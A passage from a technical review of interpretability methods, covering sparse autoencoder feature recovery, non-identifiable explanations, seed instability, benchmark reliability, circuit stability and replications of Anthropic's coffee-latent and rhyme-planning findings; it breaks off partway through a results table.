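These percentages make the SAEs look worse than they are. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. If TopK found features roughly in order of frequency, the ones it missed hardly ever occur. Such an SAE may be good enough to summarise what a model usually does, but not to find a rare and dangerous behaviour. Explained variance was 71% both for an SAE that found 43% of the features and for one that found 8%.

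### How the wrong features can give a better reconstruction

Training an SAE lowers its reconstruction error, and the true features don't always give the lowest error. Suppose that an SAE can use only one latent per text, and that the features "illness" and "hospitals" have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Out of eight texts, two are about both, one is about illness only, one is about hospitals only, and four are about neither. These are the squared errors for two possible sets of latents:

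| | True directions: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Mixed directions: (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Each text about both | 1 | 0.04 |
| Each text about one | 0 | 0.36 |
| Each text about neither | 0 | 0 |
| Total for eight texts | 2 | 0.8 |

The mixed directions have less than half the error, so training leads to them. The label "illness" might predict the first mixed latent's activations quite well. But turning that latent up to make the model write about illness would also add the concept of hospitals.

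Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied this effect in artificial data with 50 features, about 11 of them active at once. When they allowed an SAE only 5 active latents, its average squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE they built from the true features with the same limit. They also proved that under such a limit the true features are not even a local optimum, so training moves away from them wherever it starts. In a smaller example with two features active on average, they started the SAE at the correct answer and allowed it 1.8 active latents, and its latents still became mixtures of features.

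Features that tend not to occur together also mix, but with the sign reversed. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's illustration, a latent for French poetry could contain a negative amount of Harry Potter. Too many active latents also caused mixing, but the SAE still found many correct features. Having too few corrupted every latent.

This undermines the common practice of comparing SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents and choosing the design with the lowest curve. A perfect SAE would lose that comparison whenever the limit on active latents was too tight.

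The right number of active latents for a real model is unknown. Mixing makes decoder directions more alike, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the average overlap between directions as a warning sign of mixing. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, overlap rose sharply once the number of active latents fell below about 200, and probing also worked best at roughly that number. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. The measure is better at ruling out numbers that are far too low than at finding the best one, because for one Gemma layer the overlap stayed almost flat over a wide range of numbers.

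Too tight a limit on active latents can't explain the failures in Korznikov and colleagues' test, though. The SAEs had the right number of active latents, and the features in the test were independent, so there were no correlations to exploit.

### How far artificial data can stand in for a model

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test. Its data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Most features belong to hierarchies in which, for example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" only if "animal" is. Some features also tend to occur together.

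They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, reasoning that real SAEs always have fewer latents than the model has features. They then measured how well each latent detects the true feature closest to its direction. The best design, called Matryoshka, trains nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activations without the rest. It reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Probes trained on the same activations with the correct answers supplied reached 0.974. Having the answers gave the probes an unfair advantage, but their success shows that a simple classifier could read the features almost perfectly.

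Another design, Matching Pursuit, picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its match with the true features got worse.

Matryoshka's F1 score was 0.88 here, but it found less than a tenth of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' long-tailed data, partly because the two studies count different things. The F1 score is an average over latents, so it leaves out features that no latent covers. Even a perfect SAE with 4,096 latents would find only 25% of 16,384 features.

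The other difference is how crowded the feature directions are. In *SynthSAEBench*, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, which gives a figure of about 0.36. They copied the ratio of latents to dimensions from real SAEs, but overlap depends much more on the number of dimensions, and theirs was small. They argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder. Correlations between features probably would, but less crowded directions would make it easier.

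Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound because an SAE that fails when features really are directions is unlikely to work in a language model, where they may not be. This inference holds only if the artificial data are no harder than real activations in other respects, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated. The benchmark does reproduce several patterns from real models, including Matryoshka's good probing results despite poor reconstruction, so it is a reasonable place to find faults in a method. A good score is weaker evidence that the method works on real networks, which may contain structure that nobody has thought to put into the data.

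Researchers can also use known answers to check the scores themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses these data to compare trained SAEs with a perfect one built from the true directions and with damaged ones that have random weights or shuffled decoder directions. A sound score must rank the perfect SAE first and the damaged ones last.

### Two sets of directions for the same data

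Each of these tests had one correct answer and checked whether the SAE found it. But sometimes the data fit more than one answer. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence fits only one value of it. Likewise, an explanation is identifiable if the evidence fits no other explanation.

For an example, take eight short texts, each set at a different time of day, three hours apart. Suppose that a network's activations place them evenly around a circle, like a 24-hour clock face: midnight at (0, 1), 3 a.m. at (0.71, 0.71), 6 a.m. at (1, 0), and so on. (Researchers have found circular arrangements for some concepts in real language models.) An SAE with four latents could use either of these sets of directions:

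| Latents point at | Active on | Likely labels |
|---|---|---|
| midnight, 6 a.m., noon, 6 p.m. | each latent's own time and the times on either side | night, early morning, middle of the day, early evening |
| 3 a.m., 9 a.m., 3 p.m., 9 p.m. | each latent's own time and the times on either side | small hours, morning, afternoon, late evening |

The first set reconstructs the midnight text with one latent at 1, and the 3 a.m. text with the midnight and 6 a.m. latents at 0.71 each. The second set needs only one latent for the 3 a.m. text but two for the midnight text. Each set reconstructs all eight texts perfectly, with a total of 12 active latents across them and activations that add up to 9.66, so the sparsity penalty is the same. As with the duplicate French latents, training could end at either set.

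All eight labels would be accurate and would pass the prediction tests described earlier. But a researcher who had only the first set might report that the network divides the day at midnight, dawn, noon and dusk, and one who had only the second would report different divisions. The activations give no reason to prefer either report, and adding more texts set at the same eight times wouldn't change that. If texts set at noon and midnight were more common than the rest, the first set would have the lower penalty, but only because of the mix of texts.

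A 2003 theorem by David Donoho and Michael Elad gives a condition under which a sparse description is unique when the directions are already known. If no two directions have a cosine similarity above μ, and a description has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active features, no other description of the same input is as sparse. The closest pair among Korznikov and colleagues' 3,200 directions has a similarity of about 0.5, so the theorem guarantees uniqueness only for inputs with one active feature, but their inputs had 20. That limit is for the worst case, though, and TopK's 99.9% shows that recovery can succeed far beyond it.

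### Several pathways that each suffice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two ways an explanation can fail to be identifiable. The first is underspecification, where several descriptions fit the same observations, as with the clock. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour on their own. A researcher who disables one pathway may see no change because another takes over.

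The same paper gives a minimal example. A network receives an input of 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The researcher wants to find the circuit, meaning the set of components that produces the output, and tests each candidate by switching off everything outside it. The output is still correct with either A or B switched off, so "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B" all pass. A and B tie for the smallest circuit, and no preference for simplicity can break the tie because the two neurons are interchangeable.

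A different experiment can do this. The researcher gives the network an input of 0 and forces one neuron to 1, which makes the real output 1.

| Proposed circuit | Correct output when the rest is off | Correct prediction when A is forced to 1 | Correct prediction when B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | yes | yes | no |
| B alone | yes | no | yes |
| A and B | yes | yes | yes |

Only the full circuit passes every test. Choosing the right experiment was easy here because the network's design was known. In a large network, backup pathways may be active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which experiments would expose them.

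### Counting the explanations of a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations fit trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two layers of three neurons and computes XOR, a logical function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". An explanation has to specify which operations the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

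They first started from the network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They found an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical operations, or 45,543 in all. They then started from the algorithm, taking two candidate ways of computing XOR and looking for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing a step and checking that the network's output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

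One neuron can be read as computing either OR or AND. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.25 counts as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 0.75. Méloux and colleagues accept any cut-off that is consistent with the rest of the circuit, so both labels can be valid.

As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

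These counts rest on assumptions that make them large. Méloux and colleagues require every neuron's meaning to be binary, and they count the same algorithm in different neurons as a different explanation. Many of the 85 circuits presumably overlap heavily. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so there is very little evidence for telling explanations apart. On the other hand, the searches left out interpretations that spread one operation over several neurons and, for the larger networks, the densest circuits.

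So the figure of 45,543 is a poor guide to how many explanations a language model would have. Méloux and colleagues admit that the problem might not carry over to language models, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it disappears with scale. That seems fair, because their criteria are close to those used for large models. An exhaustive search of a large model is impossible, and researchers usually stop at the first circuit that works.

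### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

The second of those searches is a form of causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named steps, looks for each step in the network, and tests the match with the kind of activation swap that Huang and colleagues used on year neurons. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

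A step may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first transform a layer's activations with a reversible function, the alignment map. They swap some of the transformed numbers and then reverse the transformation. Usually the map is linear, in effect a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any reversible function at all. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

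1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations exist that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complex map can compute from them what the algorithm would do next. If every output is reachable, the map can also supply activations that produce the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

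Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which records the order of the names. With a powerful non-linear map, the accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. These models violate the fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs in practice where the theorem doesn't apply.

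Linear maps gave much better evidence. On the largest model, their accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, and came close to 100% only when training was complete. But their accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's on the task, so even a linear map may learn part of the answer.

The non-linear map had low accuracy when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the examples used to fit it, much as Potts found with his own methods on random networks. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new ones. Sutter and colleagues compare the proof to an extreme form of overfitting.

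### Narrowing the choice, or living with it

One response is to restrict which explanations count. Allowing only linear maps excludes most of the spurious fits to random networks, and a stricter sparsity rule in SAE training apparently did the same for TopK. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restriction mainly to address underspecification. But the restriction then becomes an assumption. If a network stores some information non-linearly, a linear map will miss it, and a researcher who allowed only linear maps can't use the result as evidence that the information was linear. Simplicity doesn't always decide between explanations either, as the two clocks and the two copying neurons show.

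The better remedy for overdetermination is to ask more causal questions. If the list of candidate explanations stays the same, each new experiment can rule some out but can't bring back any that failed earlier. Forcing a neuron to a new value eliminated two of the three circuits in the copying network. Swapping activations is a richer test than switching components off, but it isn't enough by itself, since Méloux and colleagues found 159 explanations that passed it perfectly. Testing on unfamiliar inputs, such as new names, may be more informative than further swaps of the same kind.

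Some philosophers and interpretability researchers accept that a network can have several valid explanations. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps someone predict or control the network, and which one to use depends on the purpose. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities and make identical predictions. The comparison is imperfect, because the two formulations agree in every case, whereas two explanations of a network may agree only on the inputs tested so far.

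When several explanations fit the evidence, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for reporting the whole set, such as "either neuron suffices", instead of only the one the method returned. A researcher who wants to find texts set late at night can use either set of clock latents. But the evidence can't support the claim that the network has a concept of afternoon and none of noon.

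## Repeat runs with the same data and method

In the clock example, two sets of latents fitted the same activations equally well. To find out how often this happens with real language models, researchers train an SAE twice on the same data and change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. If the data and method determine the latents, both runs should produce the same ones.

### Matching the latents of two runs

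An SAE's latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 30,511 in another. Researchers therefore have to pair them up first. They calculate the cosine similarity between every direction in run A and every direction in run B, then use a standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Here is an invented case with three latents per run:

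| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The best pairing is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, with a total similarity of 2.30. If a pair needs a similarity of 0.7 to count as the same feature, two of the three latents reappear in run B. At 0.5 all three do, and at 0.8 one does. If each latent could take its nearest neighbour, all three would pass at 0.7, because A1 and A2 would both take B1. A researcher could report that these two runs share 33%, 67% or 100% of their latents, or that the average similarity of the pairs is 0.77.

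Even the weaker matches are unlikely to be coincidences. In the 768 dimensions of a small model like Pythia-160M, the closest of 32,768 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.16 with a given latent. Two latents with a cosine of 0.5 are clearly related, but they are 60 degrees apart, so whether they count as a match depends on the chosen threshold.

### How many latents come back

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They matched latents between the SAEs twice, once by encoder and once by decoder, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents met this standard. Using nearest neighbours instead of one-to-one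 pairs made almost no difference. Most pairs were either very similar or not similar at all, so the figure should depend less on the threshold than in the invented example.

Shared latents tended to have similar explanations. For example, both runs had a latent for adverbs of frequency such as "often". The unshared latents, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, usually had partners with unrelated explanations. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its partner in the other run responded to short strings of characters inside longer words.

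For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, repeat runs shared 30% of their latents. Tests on Pythia-160M showed that this share fell when the SAE had more latents or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. The effect of size counts against the idea that a large enough SAE will settle on the model's true features.

Agreement across seeds also depended on the design of the SAE. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty from the first section agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with this type of penalty had found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

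Training SAEs from the same seed can also make them look more alike than they are. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Another group had matched Gemma Scope latents between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think that result probably depended on the shared seed. Their explanation is plausible if SAEs learn mostly by making small adjustments to their starting directions, as Korznikov and colleagues suspect.

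### Splitting and merging as the SAE grows

Researchers also have to choose the dictionary size (the number of latents). *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope. It uses a test called stitching, which adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error.

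Adding a latent from another SAE lowers the small SAE's error if the small SAE lacked that information, but raises it if the information was already there, because the reconstruction then contains it twice. For example, the SAE for the two-neuron layer rebuilt a French text with an activation of 2 as 1.95. A second French latent from another SAE would bring that to 3.90, so the researcher has to replace the old latent with the new one.

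Larger SAEs turned out to have both kinds of latent. Some were new, so the smaller SAEs had missed features altogether. Others covered the same ground as the smaller SAE's latents but divided it differently, and the division went both ways:

- **Splitting.** Bricken and colleagues had already seen this at Anthropic. One latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.
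- **Merging.** A small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of strength 1, the sum in the sparsity penalty falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41, so training favours the merged latent even though it adds no information.

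To look for merged latents, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, and recommend choosing the size that suits the task. This is a problem for claims about a model's basic concepts, but it matters much less for the label "Einstein", which can be accurate even if the latent has parts.

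Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so Leask and colleagues mostly used cosine similarity to classify latents as new or familiar. After exploring the data, they set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. A latent whose closest match had a similarity of 0.5 would have counted as new in GPT-2 but familiar in Gemma.

### Getting runs to agree

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the pessimism about repeat runs is premature and that researchers should make consistency a goal. Their highest consistency was 0.80, for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on 500 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M.

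The 0.80 is the average similarity of matched decoder directions, like the 0.77 in the invented example, so it isn't directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is a share of latents. The SAEs were also half the size of theirs, came from a different part of the model, and used the settings that gave the highest consistency across three runs. Choosing the settings this way is reasonable for showing what is achievable, but the result is weak evidence about SAEs that researchers tuned for other purposes.

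Still, the agreement was substantial. About 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. A language model rated how alike the two explanations in a pair were on a scale from 1 to 10, and its ratings averaged 8.3 for pairs above 0.58 and about 2 for pairs below 0.2.

Song and colleagues found TopK and the related BatchTopK the most consistent of the designs they compared, while Paulo and Belrose found TopK less consistent than SAEs with a sparsity penalty. Tuning may partly explain the difference. Song and colleagues' penalty-based SAEs also had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average consistency.

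Song and colleagues support TopK with a theorem about when sparse descriptions are unique. If an SAE always uses exactly k latents, reconstructs its input perfectly, is trained on suitable data and meets a further condition on its directions, two runs must find the same latents apart from order and scale. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, and the amount of data the theorem requires grows extremely fast. For their smallest artificial test, with 16 features and three active at once, it requires about 940,000 examples. TopK did well in that test with far fewer. With 50,000 examples, its average similarity to the true features was 0.97, against 0.63 for a standard SAE.

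More training data also helps. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller amounts, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents have stabilized.

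### Errors, or different samples of real features

Orphan latents might be errors that correspond to nothing in the model. They might also be real features, if the model has far more features than the SAE has latents and each run learns a different sample of them. Or the runs might cover the same small region of the activations but divide it up differently, as the two clocks did.

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine, and about 35% of a run's latents had no match in any of the other eight. This is far more than we would expect if every run drew evenly from one pool of features. In that case, a latent would have a 58% chance of being absent from any given other run, but only a 0.58⁸, or 1%, chance of being absent from all eight. So some latents must return nearly every time and others hardly ever. Either a pool with a few common features and many rare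 ones, or a fixed core of real features plus errors that differ from run to run, would produce this pattern.

In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average similarity between runs rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common, which gives some support to the idea of a pool. If the pool is finite, the share of unmatched latents should eventually reach zero as runs are added. However, Paulo and Belrose found that this share fell slowly, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Their nine runs are too few to be sure where the curve ends.

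Some orphans have good explanations. The one for the Supreme Court latent scored 0.87 in a detection test, although Paulo and Belrose chose it as an example because it scored well. Latents found in more runs had better explanations on average, but a significant share of those found in only one run also scored highly. These scores suggest that not all orphans are errors, but they aren't conclusive, because explanations that are too broad can still score well in detection tests, and even latents with random encoder weights sometimes pass.

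Song and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known. With 160 latents for 80 true features, an SAE's average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but two runs had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other. Runs can therefore disagree even when each has found the true features, because several latents can represent the same feature. However, the 0.95 covers only the 80 best-matching latents, so the others may have been poor. With 80 latents for 800 features, similarity to the true features fell to 0.75 and similarity between runs to 0.60. Real SAEs are probably closer to this second case, in which the runs disagreed and also matched the true features less accurately.

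Some evidence also supports the third possibility. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, Gerasimov and colleagues found that seed-dependent latents contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in low-dimensional regions that do reappear from run to run.

Stitching could help separate these cases. A researcher could add an orphan from one run to another run of the same size and check whether this lowers the error on new text. If it does, the second run had missed something. A mixture of two features might also lower the error, so the researcher should then increase the orphan's activation and check whether the model's output changes in the way expected from the orphan's label. An orphan that passes both tests is unlikely to be a mistake, even if it appears in no other run.

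### When the benchmark gives a different winner

Seeds affect the scores of SAEs as well as their latents. SAEBench is the standard set of tests for comparing SAE designs, and many of its measures involve random choices, such as which latents to explain. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits six of its evaluations, in part by running each one five times on the same public SAE. If the five scores have a standard deviation s, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 3.9s before the gap is unlikely to be noise:

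| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| RAVEL, changing the intended fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

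Two of the six evaluations failed the audit outright. One was spurious correlation removal (SCR), which starts with a probe for a profession, trained on biased examples in which, say, all the doctors are men. SCR switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. On artificial data, with the usual ten latents switched off, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE. With 500 switched off, better SAEs tended to score lower (the rank correlation between score and true quality was −0.64).

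Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents that matter most for recognising one profession and checks whether the probes for other professions still work. With ten latents, its scores had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.03). With 50 or more, the scores got worse as training went on for all four SAEs in one comparison. The audit recommends against using either measure.

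The other evaluations are steadier, but they often fail to distinguish similar SAEs. The audit compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained with three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores showed a reliable difference between the variants, and four of those were basic measures such as reconstruction error. On nine scores, each seed gave a different best variant. Picking winners at random would produce this result on about 13 of the 34, and an appendix to the audit acknowledges that the count proves nothing by itself. But it does show that when each variant is trained only once, the apparent winner can depend on the seed.

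Larger differences are safer to believe. When the audit compared BatchTopK with Matryoshka SAEs at two levels of sparsity, the measures broadly agreed on the ranking. But a lead of 0.01 on auto-interpretability from one run of each SAE is no evidence that one design is better. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 1 to 10% of the data often matched or beat the reference on SAEBench. This result needs the same caution, because the extra data may not have helped, or the benchmark may have failed to detect an improvement.

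A steady score can still depend only on an SAE's encoder and not on its decoder. When the audit shuffled an SAE's decoder, so that each latent added back the wrong direction, the five-latent probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857 and the auto-interpretability score stayed at 0.790. But RAVEL's score for leaving other facts unchanged fell from 0.697 to 0.290. This supports the earlier interpretation that the frozen SAEs' good probing and explanation scores also came from the encoder.

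### Circuits that change with the sample

Repeat runs are also a problem for circuits, which researchers often describe by the connections, or edges, between components. To measure how much an edge matters, a researcher runs the model on one input, swaps in that edge's signal from an altered input, and records the change in the output. Doing this for every edge is slow, so a method called EAP-IG estimates the change from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each signal. It averages these gradients over several steps between the two inputs. The researcher then averages each edge's scores over a dataset and keeps the highest-scoring edges.

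Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable circuits are in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on three standard tasks. They made 100 new datasets by drawing examples from the original with replacement, so some examples appeared more than once and others not at all, and searched for a circuit with each one. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges the circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them. The average was 0.56, the same as for two 25-edge circuits that share 18 edges. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

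Newly generated datasets gave 0.79 and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80, so the circuits were more stable than the first figure suggests. Drawing with replacement leaves only about 63% of the distinct examples in each dataset, so the first figure partly reflects the effect of having less data.

Some of the variation comes from the model itself. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured edges exactly, without the gradient shortcut, an edge's importance typically varied between inputs by about half its average. With the simpler gradient method that EAP-IG builds on, the variation was often larger than the average. Averaging over many inputs reduces the error. If the variation equals the average, using 100 inputs reduces the error to about 10% of the average. But a small change in score can still move an edge near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

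In some cases, the method's settings mattered more than the data. On a task about choosing a later year, two combinations of settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges in Llama, with only about three edges in common. When each circuit was run on its own, its output differed from the full model's on about 20% of inputs, so neither was preferable on accuracy. We would expect this if the circuit isn't identifiable, but Méloux and colleagues point out that instability alone can't prove that, because noise may also contribute.

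Many of the unstable circuits were also poor explanations. Across models and tasks, circuits found on resampled data disagreed with the full model on an average of 44% of inputs. On another task, working out who receives something in a sentence about two people, every circuit found in the instruction-trained Llama was wrong at least 69% of the time. Low overlap between circuits this poor shows that the search failed, but we can't infer from it whether a good circuit for the task would be stable.

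## Replications on other and larger models

A latent or circuit found in every run on one model may still be absent from another. This matters because much of the best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own Claude models. Outsiders can't inspect those models, so they can only try the same methods on models whose weights are public. Such attempts test whether a finding generalises, and a failure could mean either that the original finding was wrong or that the models differ.

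### The coffee latent and the coffin latent

In the 2024 work that produced the Golden Gate Bridge latent, Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. It claimed that SAEs find interpretable features in large models and that people can steer the models with those features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested both claims on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, using a public collection of SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. A small OpenAI model, o4-mini, had written the latents' labels.

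The basic results reproduced. A latent in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, though it missed some, such as "ristretto". Using Anthropic's approach, Ronge and colleagues wrote sentences at four levels of relevance, from quantum physics to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse, and the latent's activation rose with each level. The model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita when it was not steered and with coffee when the latent was turned up. Latents for grief and for phrases like "would have" also behaved as their labels suggested.

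Other labels were misleading. A latent in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A "Morocco" latent responded to "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly about climate change, was active on nearly 97% of all tokens.

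The coffin latent was at least consistent, since the label "words containing coff" would have predicted both when it was active and what steering it did. The mistake was therefore in the explainer's label, perhaps because coffee is a more common topic than coffins. Ronge and colleagues see a deeper problem, since Anthropic wanted to find features that match human concepts, and a string of letters isn't one. Either way, a user who picked this latent by its label would have had no warning that the label was wrong.

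Labels also failed to tell similar latents apart. Five latents in layer 18 had coffee-related labels, and Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to match each label. After they put the activations on a common scale, the matching latent was the most active for only two of the five lists. The latent labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" depended on phrases like "cup of" and "drank". It was active on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone.

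Steering was fragile, and its effects depended on both layer and strength. It worked best in the middle layers, tended to produce chaotic text in early layers, and had little effect in late ones. A tennis latent at strength 1 changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only at strength 2. A latent for coffee's effects on health produced mentions of coffee at strength 5 and tea at 6, and by 8 the grammar was breaking down. Some latents had no visible effect below 10. Anthropic had reported that strengths between −5 and 5 barely affect a model's scores on a general knowledge test, but a latent with no effect at all would also leave those scores unchanged.

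Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and give no failure rates, so their study doesn't show how often labels are wrong. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to rule out a method for safety-critical use. That is a reasonable standard for safety, but it doesn't measure how reliable labels are in general. Huang and colleagues did measure this for neurons. The SAEs that Ronge and colleagues tested were also about a thousand times smaller than Anthropic's largest, and a larger one might have given coffee and coffins separate latents.

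### Anthropic's claim that Claude plans its rhymes

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it writes a rhyming couplet, picks the rhyme word before it starts the second line. This is a more ambitious claim about how a model works than showing that a direction pushes its output towards coffee words. Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) summarises the evidence and tests the claim on open models.

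Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that imitates what a layer computes, and in the cross-layer version each latent can write to several later layers. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude tended to end the next line with "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. The researchers then suppressed these latents and injected one for "green", testing one position in the text at a time, and the ending changed only when they intervened at the line break.

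They also tried the injection on a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. Because the sample was random, the claim doesn't rest on one well-chosen poem.

The alternative to planning is improvisation, where the model writes the line and looks for a rhyme only when it gets to the last word. To separate the two, Jacopin splits Anthropic's claim into three:

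1. The intervention works at one position only.
2. That position is the line break, several words before the rhyme.
3. Latents for the planned word are active at the line break before the line begins.

The first claim could be true of a model that improvises, because an intervention just before the rhyme could simply push the model towards another word. The second and third claims are both needed to show planning.

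### Seven combinations of model and transcoder

Jacopin ran the test on four open models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion weights. His prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last word, such as one whose final lines are "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". He suppressed latents for the expected rhyme ("out") and injected a latent for another word ("around"). He tried every position in the prompt at eight strengths and recorded the probability that the model would write the injected word next. These are the best results for each combination:

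| Model | Latents in the transcoder | Expected rhyme | Probability before | Highest probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | -out | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.48 |
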